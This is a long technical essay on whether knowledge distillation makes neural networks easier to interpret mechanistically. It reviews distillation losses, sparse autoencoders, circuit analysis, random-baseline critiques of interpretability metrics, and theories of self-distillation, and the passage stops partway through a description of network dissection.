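# Are distilled neural networks easier to interpret mechanistically than networks trained from scratch?

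## Distillation, interpretability and the comparison that would answer the question

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small network that takes less compute to run than a large one and performs almost as well. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers by finding out what its parts do. Distillation changes the signal a network learns from, so it could also change what researchers find when they study those parts. The question is whether a distilled network is easier to interpret than the same network trained without a teacher.

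Distillation could plausibly make a network either easier or harder to interpret. A teacher's outputs show which wrong answers are nearly right, as well as which answer is right. A student trained on this information has less need to memorize the oddities of single training examples, so it may learn a few clean, reusable features. But the teacher is usually the bigger network. A student that has to match its outputs closely may need to represent most of the same distinctions in a much smaller network, and crowded representations are hard to interpret.

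It's also possible that the teacher makes no difference to the final trained network. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) proves that for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, a distilled student and a student trained on true labels converge to the same solution. The teacher only makes training more efficient, and the gain is larger when the labels are noisier. If deep networks behaved like this, a fully trained distilled student would have the same internals as one trained on true labels. They probably don't, because a deep network can reach nearly the same loss with many different internal arrangements, and the teacher could influence which one the student learns.

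### The training signal

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary use. In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Ordinary training gives the network only the correct class for each example. Distillation gives the student soft targets, meaning the teacher's whole probability distribution.

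Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong answers reveal a lot about how it generalizes. An image classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. When the teacher is confident, both probabilities are so small that they hardly affect training. Suppose the teacher's logits are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At temperature $T=1$, the probabilities are about 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005. At $T=4$, they are about 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06, so the student can learn something from the ranking of the wrong answers.

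In the standard form of distillation, the student minimizes a weighted sum of two terms:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_s^{(1)}\big) \;+\; \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t^{(T)}\,\big\|\,p_s^{(T)}\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the labels, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student, at temperature 1, gives to the correct class $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i p_{t,i}\log(p_{t,i}/p_{s,i})$, which is zero only when the student's softened probabilities $p_s$ equal the teacher's, $p_t$. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 removes the teacher and gives ordinary training, so a network with the student's architecture, trained this way on the same data, is a from-scratch control. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy with the soft targets, which has the same gradients because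 it differs from the divergence only by a term that doesn't depend on the student. They usually got the best results with a much lower weight on the labels than on the teacher.

The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the terms steady when the temperature changes. The gradient of the divergence with respect to a student logit $z_i$ is $(p_{s,i}-p_{t,i})/T$. At high temperatures, with $N$ classes and logits centred on zero, this is approximately $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit. Without the correction, doubling the temperature would therefore cut the teacher's influence roughly fourfold. By the same approximation, distillation at very high temperatures amounts to fitting the teacher's logits by least squares. At lower temperatures, matching the teacher's logits for very unlikely classes matters much less, which seems to help very small students. Hinton and colleagues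 found that temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best for a student with 30 units per layer, while all temperatures above 8 gave similar results for students with 300 or more.

Distillation usually raises accuracy, which is why engineers use it, but the gain complicates comparisons of interpretability. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network trained without regularization made 146, or 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20.

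All of this describes logit distillation, in which only the outputs have to match. In feature distillation, the student also learns from the teacher's intermediate representations, as *Integrating Knowledge Distillation Methods* (2026) explains, so training directly shapes the part of the network that interpretability researchers study. Self-distillation uses a teacher with the same architecture as the student. With language models, developers also choose whose text the student trains on. If they keep only the text the teacher wrote, the student sees one sampled token at each position and loses the rest of the teacher's distribution. In on-policy distillation, which Song and Zheng review in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), the student writes the text and the teacher gives feedback on it. A common version, described in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation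 of Large Language Models* (2026), runs both models on the student's unfinished text and compares their next-token probabilities at each step. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that the source of the text and the format of the feedback are separate choices, so a student can get full soft targets on a fixed text, or only written corrections on text it wrote itself.

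### What researchers look for inside a network

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse engineering as breaking the network into parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing them. Even the first step is hard, because many single neurons, the obvious choice of parts, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to only one concept is monosemantic.

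Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in its activations. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, one per neuron, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of neurons. A network can represent more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that aren't all at right angles to each other, which is called superposition.

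For example, two neurons can represent three features as arrows 120 degrees apart, with A at (0, 1), B at (−0.87, −0.5) and C at (0.87, −0.5). When only one feature is active, the two neurons together identify it. But the first neuron responds to two of the features and the second to all three, so someone who studied the neurons one at a time would find both polysemantic. When B and C are active together, they add up to (0, −1), which looks like the opposite of A, so the scheme works only if features rarely occur together.

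A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to recover the arrows. It rewrites an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \text{minimizing}\quad \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset and the $\mathbf{d}_i$ are unit-length dictionary directions. The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most of the coefficients $f_i$ to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million dictionary entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a given token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance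 in the activations. A transcoder is a similar sparse network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input.

A circuit is the set of components and connections that uses features to produce some behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete example from a model trained on Python code with most of its weights at zero. The model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues checked it using ablation, which means removing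 or corrupting a component to see how much a behaviour depends on it. The model could still do the task when they froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, but its performance collapsed when they ablated the few nodes inside.

### What "easier to interpret" can mean

In one sense, a network is interpretable if its individual units match human concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measures this in image networks by comparing the image regions that activate a unit with regions people have labelled.

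Another is that a short description captures what a feature responds to. Researchers usually automate this test, which is often called AutoInterp. In the version used in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads up to 15 text passages that strongly activate a dictionary entry and writes a description. A second copy of the model then gets the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the entry, and has to identify which ones do. The score is the second copy's accuracy, so guessing earns 0.5. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, object that such a score may be low either because the entry has no clear meaning or because the first model described it poorly.

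A network might also count as easier to interpret if an SAE can reconstruct its activations accurately with few active features. The usual measure of accuracy is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. Comparisons of explained variance are only meaningful at the same sparsity, because an SAE can nearly always reconstruct better with more active features.

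These scores all concern representations. For computation, the natural measure is the size of the smallest faithful circuit, meaning one that reproduces what the full network does on the task. Gao and colleagues set a performance level for each of 20 small tasks, prune the model as far as they can while still reaching it, and count the connections that remain. Their weight-sparse models needed circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar pretraining loss. The researchers call circuit size only a proxy, and they spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that a person could understand it. Human effort is probably the more important measure, but almost nobody measures it directly.

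A network could have thousands of features that are each easy to describe but connected in a way nobody can follow. So a result about one sense of interpretability doesn't carry over to the others without further evidence.

### Scores that random networks also earn

Tests against random baselines suggest that nearly equal AutoInterp scores for SAEs trained on a student and on a from-scratch control would not show that the two networks are about equally interpretable.

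Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the SAE. In one baseline, the dictionary directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. This baseline scored 0.88 on AutoInterp, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. But the constraint leaves considerable room for learning, because a unit vector with cosine 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned in training, which is a lot in a space with thousands of dimensions. The stricter baselines are more informative. With the directions frozen, a single dictionary entry predicted concepts such as sentiment or profession with an accuracy of 0.70, the same as in the trained SAE. Freezing the encoder (the part that determines when an entry is active) did more damage, though roughly 30% of entries still got AutoInterp scores above 0.7.

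They also built artificial activations out of 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions to check which ones SAEs recover. In the more realistic version, where some features are much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. If distillation mainly affects rare features, an SAE could miss the effect completely while reconstructing both networks' activations well.

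In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs normally but randomized the network under study, which is closer to comparing two networks. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, SAEs trained on models with random weights got description scores similar to those from trained models. The gap was clearer in the small models, so the problem may be milder for small students. Scores also rose with model size in both trained and random models, which alone would distort a comparison between a large teacher and a small student. The trained and random models did differ in the range of tokens that activated an entry. In trained models this range widened in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models entries in later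 layers still responded to one or a few specific tokens.

AutoInterp scores are also noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran AutoInterp five times on one unchanged SAE and estimated that the scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.016 before the difference is meaningful. That figure excludes the variation from retraining the SAE or the network. When Chanin compared four variants of one SAE design, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and AutoInterp wasn't one of the seven.

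Some scores distinguish trained SAEs from random baselines better than others. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested several measures that use human-labelled images. One fell to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and random activations, another barely changed, and a third was higher for an untrained SAE than for the trained ones. On this evidence, I think random baselines are a minimum requirement.

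Circuit scores depend on how the ablation experiment is run, so the same circuit can look faithful under one method and poor under another. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in such an experiment, including whether to replace a component's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined had made the same choices. Circuit sizes in two networks are therefore comparable only if the researcher makes the same choices for both.

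### Student, teacher and control

Studies of distilled networks make three comparisons, and each lets different things vary besides the presence of a teacher.

| Comparison | Size | Accuracy | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student against teacher | Usually differs | Usually differs | Student may start from some of the teacher's weights |
| Student against from-scratch control | Same | Usually differs | Differ if the student starts from the teacher's weights |
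| Student against control of equal accuracy | Same, if the control can catch up without growing | Same | Differ if the student starts from the teacher's weights |

Comparing a student with its teacher is the easiest option, because both networks already exist. Haskins and Adams (2025) do this in *Distilled Circuits* with the language model GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, and its distilled version DistilGPT2, which has 6 layers and 82 million. They find that the student often relies more heavily on fewer components. That might be an effect of distillation, but a six-layer network has fewer components to rely on, and a six-layer model trained on plain text might look the same. On a task of continuing number sequences, the correct answer's logit also beats a wrong one's by less in the student (3.75) than in the teacher (6.12). *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares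 the same pair of models. Work like this can show how much of a teacher's mechanism the student keeps, but not whether having a teacher made the student easier to interpret. The exception is self-distillation, where the teacher has the same architecture as the student, so a teacher that learned from labels alone can serve as a from-scratch control.

Comparing a student with a network of the same size trained from scratch removes the effect of size, but the answer still depends on how interpretability is measured. In *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2023) counted the units in image classifiers that match human concepts and found 312 in the student and 275 in the control, averaged over three training runs. In *What Do Students Learn?*, Kang and Kim (2026) trained 20 networks of each kind and found that students used about 60 features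 per image, while controls used about 71. Czufarow and Babin (2026) got the opposite result in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, where they tested whether heatmaps of the pixels behind a decision fall on the right parts of the image. On the fine-grained version of that test, their students did worse than an undistilled baseline in all five settings.

Differences in accuracy remain a confound in most of this work. Han and colleagues' student classified 70.80% of test images correctly and the control 69.94%. Kang and Kim's students were also more accurate than their controls. A network that has learned its task better may have cleaner features for that reason alone, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports a link between a representation's interpretability and how well it generalizes. I doubt that less than one percentage point of accuracy accounts for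 37 extra concept-matching units, but ruling it out would require knowing how much the count varies with accuracy among networks trained without a teacher.

A test of whether soft targets make a network easier to interpret, beyond improving its performance, needs a from-scratch control that performs equally well. Someone choosing how to train a small network that people will later inspect does not need to match accuracy, because any readability that comes with higher accuracy is still a benefit.

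Neither control accounts for starting weights by itself. If a student starts with some of the teacher's layers and its control starts from random weights, a difference between them may come from the inherited weights. Starting both from the same weights removes this problem. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) does this with pretrained models. One copy of the student learns from a teacher, another gets ordinary fine-tuning, and a third gets no further training. The study measures interactions, the joint effects of sets of input words on the output. Distillation shrinks most interactions to nearly zero, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do this to the same degree. This is decent evidence that the teacher's signal matters when starting weights are equal, though it covers only the last stage of training.

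Matching the student and control on accuracy is harder than giving them the same starting weights, because it requires changing something else. A researcher can train the control for longer, give it more data or stop the student early, but any of these could also affect the features. Making the control larger would make the two networks differ in size. In work outside distillation, Gao and colleagues plot circuit size against pretraining loss for many networks and compare the resulting curves. Doing the same for students and controls, with many checkpoints of each, would at least keep the result from depending on a single stopping point.

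## How a teacher's probabilities constrain what the student learns

One well-known theory of distillation predicts that learning from a teacher reduces the student's solution to fewer components. Another predicts the opposite, that the student learns features it would have missed without a teacher. Both predictions depend on how soft targets change the student's gradients, and a single training image is enough to show this.

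### One image, four targets

Suppose an image shows a dog, and the teacher's logits for dog, wolf and car are 5, 3 and 1. The teacher's probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at temperature $T=1$, and about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $T=4$. Label smoothing mixes the correct label with a uniform distribution over the classes and needs no teacher. With a mixing weight of 0.1, its targets are 0.93, 0.03 and 0.03.

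For each of these targets, the gradient with respect to a logit is the student's probability minus the target probability. (In distillation, the $T^2$ factor in the loss leaves an extra factor of $T$.) Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a negative number means that the logit rises. These are the gradients for a student that already gives dog a probability of 0.90, and wolf and car 0.05 each:

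| Target | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Teacher, $T=1$ | +0.03 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| Teacher, $T=4$ | 0.00 | −0.24 | +0.24 |

Training on the correct label raises dog's logit and lowers the other two, and it never quite stops because softmax can't reach a probability of exactly 1. Label smoothing pushes the logits the same way but stops once dog's is about 3.3 above each of the others. The teacher's targets at $T=1$ lower dog's logit slightly and raise wolf's relative to car's. At $T=4$, the student's softened probabilities are about 0.51 for dog and 0.25 each for wolf and car. Dog's probability is already close to the teacher's, so nearly all the gradient goes toward ranking wolf above car.

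A student that can match the teacher exactly will end up with the same logit gaps at either temperature, with dog 2 above wolf and 4 above car, because two softened distributions are equal only if the gaps between their logits are equal. Temperature only changes which errors influence training most, but this matters a lot for a student too small to correct them all.

Label smoothing also gives every picture of a dog the same target probabilities, whereas a teacher's probabilities vary because some dogs look more like wolves than others. To match them, the student has to represent whatever makes a dog look like a wolf, which the labels don't require.

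### Distillation as a kind of label smoothing

Label smoothing trains a network on the target $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha u$, where $q$ is the correct label and $u$ is the uniform distribution. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019) point out that distillation at $T=1$ replaces $u$ with the teacher's probabilities $p_t$, so the target becomes $(1-\alpha)q+\alpha p_t$. They conclude that distillation works largely as regularization, discouraging overconfident and overcomplicated fits, and that this matters at least as much as information about which classes are similar.

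Their main evidence is that poorly trained teachers also improve their students. They trained a ResNet-18 for one epoch on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and it classified only 15.48% of test images correctly. Distilling from it raised the accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student by 2.27 percentage points, compared with 2.67 points when the teacher was a fully trained ResNet-18. But chance accuracy is 1%, about a fifteenth of what this teacher achieved, so its outputs probably contained some information about which classes look alike.

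Raising the temperature flattens the student's probabilities as well as the teacher's, so in the example the student still has to reproduce logit gaps of 2 and 4. A uniform target would pull both gaps to zero. It is therefore misleading to argue, as Yuan and colleagues also do, that higher temperatures make distillation more like label smoothing because the teacher's probabilities become more uniform.

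The two methods also differ in what they do to representations. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) examines activations in the penultimate layer. The last layer compares an image's activations with one template per class, and the closer they are to a template, the higher that class's logit. Label smoothing sets equal targets for all wrong classes, so it pulls the activations close to the correct class's template and makes them equally distant from all the others. In the paper's plots, smoothing turns broad clusters of images into tight ones, and three classes form a regular triangle. It also removes almost all of the continuous variation in how close pictures of poodles come to the cluster for tench, a kind of fish. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reproduces the tight clusters and reports that smoothing also pushes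 similar classes further apart, which makes them easier to distinguish.

Tight, well-separated clusters are simple partly because they contain little information besides the class, so their simplicity doesn't necessarily make them more interpretable. A student that matches an ordinary teacher's logits can't have such clusters. Those logits vary within a class, and because the last layer is linear, that variation must already be present in the activations before it.

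This variation matters for distillation. On handwritten digits, Müller and colleagues trained one teacher with dropout (a different regularizer) and another with label smoothing. The smoothed teacher had slightly lower test error (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student had higher error (0.91% against 0.74%). A 2026 review, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, accordingly describes distillation as partly an adaptive form of label smoothing and partly a transfer of information about the wrong classes.

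### How much a linear student copies

Linear classifiers are the clearest example of how much soft targets can determine what a student learns. In *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, Phuong and Lampert (2019) study a teacher with weights $\mathbf{w}_*$ that gives an input $\mathbf{x}$ the probability $\sigma(\mathbf{w}_*\cdot\mathbf{x})$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the two-class version of softmax. Because the sigmoid is invertible, the student can learn the exact value of $\mathbf{w}_*\cdot\mathbf{x}$ from each soft label, but only its sign from a hard label. If the teacher has $d$ weights, the student can almost always recover them exactly from $d$ training examples with soft labels.

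A teacher with weights $(2,-1)$ gives the input $(1,0)$ a probability of 0.88, so a student that matches it must have $w_1=2$. The teacher gives $(1,1)$ a probability of 0.73, so the student must also have $w_1+w_2=1$. Only the teacher's weights satisfy both equations. Hard labels would put both inputs in the same class, and infinitely many weight vectors do that. With fewer than $d$ examples, the student learns the part of $\mathbf{w}_*$ that lies in the span of the examples.

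Matching the teacher's probabilities does not by itself make the student simpler than its teacher. If the teacher relies on every input a little, so does a student that copies its weights, and the student also inherits whatever the teacher memorized. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) tests this kind of inheritance in neural networks. Its teachers fit a finite set of input-label pairs perfectly, and its students see only some of those pairs, with the teacher's soft labels. These labels can still leak what the teacher memorized about the pairs held back, which suggests that soft targets don't always filter out the oddities of single examples.

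Phuong and Lampert extend their result to deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn. With enough data, the product of the student's matrices converges to the teacher's weights. But many sets of matrices have the same product. If one layer rotates the hidden activations and the next layer undoes the rotation, the outputs stay the same, but each hidden neuron responds to a different mixture of inputs. So matching the teacher's outputs perfectly doesn't determine whether the student's neurons are monosemantic.

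A linear student trained on true labels can reach the same solution as one trained on a teacher's probabilities because the noise in the labels averages out. If inputs like $\mathbf{x}$ belong to a class 87% of the time, their hard labels average 0.87. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* covers this linear case and one non-convex problem, approximating a matrix by a rank-one matrix, where it proves that both signals also lead to the same optimum. In its experiments, distilled GPT-2 students reached a given validation loss in fewer steps than students trained on plain text, especially on text whose next token was hard to predict.

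### Repeated self-distillation in kernel regression

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) provides the best theoretical case for simpler students. It studies kernel regression, which represents a function as a weighted sum of basis functions. These basis functions depend on the training inputs and a fixed measure of similarity, the kernel, but not on the labels. The method picks the function that minimizes a chosen penalty, such as one on curvature, among all functions with a mean squared training error of at most $\epsilon$.

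The first fit shrinks each component of the labels. Suppose $z_k$ is the component of the labels along the $k$-th eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and $d_k$ is the matching eigenvalue, which is large for patterns that the penalty allows cheaply. The fitted predictions contain $z_k\,d_k/(d_k+c_0)$, where $c_0$ is a positive number that depends on $\epsilon$. Self-distillation then uses these predictions as the labels for a new fit, which shrinks them again. After $t$ rounds, the original component has been multiplied by

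$$B_t[k] = \prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{d_k}{d_k+c_i}.$$

Every factor is below 1, and the factors are smallest for the components with small eigenvalues. For example, if two components have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, and $c$ is kept at 0.1 for simplicity, the first fit multiplies them by 0.91 and 0.50. After three rounds of self-distillation, the total factors are 0.68 and 0.06, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.8 to 11.

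Mobahi and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any two eigenvalues $d_k > d_j$, the ratio between the two multipliers after $t$ fits is at least $a^t$, for some $a > 1$. The result holds for as many rounds as they can guarantee a nonzero solution. A single fit with a looser error limit doesn't have the same effect. In the example, one fit favours the stronger component by at most a factor of 10, the ratio of the eigenvalues, however large $c$ gets.

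Repeated self-distillation eventually reduces the solution to the zero function. The labels shrink each round while the error limit stays the same, until the zero function is within the limit and has the lowest possible penalty. In an example with 11 noisy points from a sine curve, the fit improved at first, then became too smooth, and collapsed after the fourth fit. In long chains of self-distillation with ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy rose over the first rounds and then declined, as the theory predicts.

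They call the later solutions "sparser" because some multipliers become negligible next to others, though none has to reach zero. This differs from the sparsity that researchers look for with a sparse autoencoder, where different inputs activate different dictionary entries. In kernel regression, the same few basis functions dominate for every input.

Using fewer basis functions also doesn't imply monosemantic neurons. A basis function here can be something like a smooth wave over the whole input space that doesn't correspond to any concept. A network could also compute two such functions with a thousand neurons that each respond to a mixture of both. The theory doesn't model neurons, so it doesn't predict which arrangement training would produce.

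The shrinking also depends on the exact procedure. Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, study linear regression in which each round fits a mixture of the true labels and the previous predictions. The mixture and the penalty can change between rounds. If the inputs vary unusually strongly in $s$ directions, $s$ rounds give the best predictions in a broad class of methods, and fewer rounds are not enough. Of the $s+1$ penalties in the best solution, $s$ are negative. A small negative penalty enlarges components instead of shrinking them. With $c=-0.05$, the two components in the example are multiplied by about 1.05 and 2, so the weak one grows the most. The best solution also predicts better than principal components regression, which keeps the strongest components and drops the rest. So the self-distilled model that predicts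 best isn't necessarily the one with the fewest components.

### Why a student might learn more features

The case for the opposite prediction comes from *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020), which considers "multi-view" data, where any of several features is enough to identify a class. For instance, a person can recognize a car from its headlights, wheels or windows. In the paper's simplest example, features $v_1$ and $v_2$ each indicate class 1, while $v_3$ and $v_4$ each indicate class 2. Most images (80%) contain both features of their class, and the rest contain only one. Each image also contains a faint trace of a feature from the other class, much as a headlight can look a bit like a cat's eye.

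A network trained on labels quickly learns one feature per class, and its random starting weights determine which one. If it learns $v_1$ and $v_3$, it classifies 90% of the training images correctly, and the gradient on those images (probability minus target) is close to zero. The other 10% are too few for it to learn $v_2$ and $v_4$, so it memorizes those images from their noise. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

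An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks with different starting weights, which together have learned all four features. For an image with $v_1$, $v_2$ and a trace of $v_4$, the ensemble's outputs for the two classes are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that hasn't learned $v_4$ outputs 0 for class 2, and the mismatch produces a gradient until the student learns $v_4$. Training on the label can't produce this gradient, because the label for class 2 is also 0.

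Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this for two-layer convolutional networks and data with many classes, each with two features. If a small fraction $\mu$ of images show only one of their class's features clearly, a label-trained network misclassifies about $\mu/2$ of all images, while the ensemble and its student each misclassify at most $0.001\mu$. In self-distillation, a label-trained network then learns to match a second network that started from different weights. It ends up with the features of both, and its error falls to at most $0.26\mu$.

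Their experiments are consistent with this account, but also with another. On CIFAR-100, averaging the outputs of ten label-trained ResNet-34 networks raised accuracy from 71.66% to 76.85%, while averaging those of ten distilled ones raised it only from 73.57% to 75.60%. The researchers conclude that each student had already learned most of the ensemble's features, so the students had little to add to one another. But the gain would also be small if all the students had learned the same reduced set of features. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for similarity among the students than for each student having more features.

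### Opposite predictions about feature counts

Both theories make predictions about self-distillation. In kernel regression with positive penalties, every extra fit lowers every multiplier, so the number of multipliers above any given threshold never rises. With multi-view data, each network learns one of two features per class. If two networks learn independently and each feature is equally likely, then on average they differ on half the classes and together have 1.5 features per class.

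| Training signal | Kernel regression | Multi-view data |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | All basis functions, shrunk once | 1 of 2 features per class |
| One round of self-distillation | The same number or fewer above a threshold | About 1.5 of 2 |
| An ensemble with the student's architecture | As for self-distillation | 2 of 2 |

The theories differ mainly because they make different assumptions about what the student can learn. Kernel regression starts with a fixed set of basis functions, and the first fit already uses them all, so distillation can only reweight them. In the multi-view theory, the network learns its own features, and training on labels leaves some of them unlearned.

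Kernel regression and the multi-view theory make different assumptions about the teacher. In kernel regression, a given set of labels has only one best fit, so every member of an ensemble would be identical and a teacher could add nothing. In the multi-view theory, networks with different starting weights learn different features, and the student benefits from those its teacher happened to learn.

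Real networks seem to fit each theory in some respects. Allen-Zhu and Li mostly failed to distil ensembles of models that use fixed random features. In one case on CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 73.29% accuracy but its student only 68.82%, slightly below the best single model. Ordinary networks did benefit from distillation, which suggests that feature learning matters. But the multi-view theory doesn't explain why accuracy declined after many rounds of self-distillation in the ResNets that Mobahi and colleagues trained.

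Distillation could also lower a feature count even if the multi-view theory is right. Suppose the network in the four-feature example has 1,000 training images, learns two class features, and memorizes up to 100 images. A student that has all four class features doesn't need to memorize any images. If a measurement counts memorized patterns as features, the student will appear to have far fewer features, although it has learned twice as many class features. Kang and Kim's finding that students use fewer features per image than controls therefore doesn't by itself refute the theory. A good test would have to separate features that recur across a class from patterns specific to a few images.

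Neither theory covers the most common case, a small student with one large teacher. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives a more general bound, which relates the student's generalization to the teacher's and to how closely the student's training process follows the teacher's. But a student could follow its teacher closely whether the teacher uses many features or few, so the bound doesn't support one prediction over the other.

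### Changing the amount of data

If distillation were just label smoothing, the two should help by similar amounts however much data the student has. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues tested this in a 2024 workshop paper, *Testing knowledge distillation theories with dataset size*, and reported the full results in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025). They trained a teacher on a whole dataset, then trained pairs of networks on part of it. The two networks in a pair had the same architecture and training settings, but one learned from labels and the other from the teacher. A third kind of network learned from smoothed labels. On CIFAR-100, the results were:

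| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with labels | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.44% | +0.48 | +9.77 |
| 10% | 35.36% | +0.38 | +25.46 |
| 40% | 65.66% | +0.60 | +8.75 |
| 100% | 74.42% | +0.47 | +2.12 |

Label smoothing added about half a point throughout, while the gain from distillation varied more than tenfold. This is strong evidence that the teacher transfers information. It is less informative about the usual comparison between a student and a from-scratch control, where all the networks train on the same data. A student trained on 10% of the data learns indirectly from the other 90% through its teacher. That advantage disappears when the student trains on all the data, and regularization could account for more of the 2-point gain that remains.

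The gains also shrank when the researchers replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single most probable class, and grew at higher temperatures. Lanzillotta and colleagues attribute this to smoother targets, but uniformly smoothed labels did so little that the differences between the wrong classes must matter too.

They then compared the networks' internal representations. For each pair of images, they took the inner product of the two penultimate-layer activation vectors, which measures how similarly a network represents the two images, and compared these similarities across networks. In image classifiers, students resembled their teacher more than label-trained networks did, especially with little data. Students with different starting weights also resembled one another more than any other pair of networks did. This happened even though the students were trained to match only the teacher's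 outputs and their predictions never fully agreed with the teacher's.

However, a comparison of individual neurons was inconclusive. These results are compatible because rotating all the activations changes what each neuron responds to but preserves every inner product. As in deep linear networks, soft targets seem to constrain the overall geometry of a representation much more than the role of any one neuron.

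In language models, even the geometric result often failed, because students were less similar to their teacher than label-trained networks were. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that distillation may work through different mechanisms there, so theories that fit image classifiers may not apply.

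## Concept detectors and heatmaps in distilled image classifiers

Soft targets do little to determine what each neuron does, so researchers have to measure directly whether a student's neurons are easier to interpret. Han and colleagues counted more concept-matching units in the student and concluded that distillation improves interpretability as well as accuracy. The increase seems real, and higher accuracy doesn't explain it. But the count measures something much narrower than interpretability, and studies that judge students by heatmaps disagree about whether distillation helps.

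### Network dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed the counting method in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a collection of images called Broden, with labels for the regions that show particular objects, scenes, object parts, materials, textures and colours. Each unit in a convolutional layer produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers showing how strongly the unit responds in each part of an image. Network dissection compares these maps with the labels in four steps:

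1. Run all the images through the network and find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and keep only the regions above the threshold.
3. For each concept, add up the area where these regions overlap the labelled ones, and divide it by the total area that either of them covers. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
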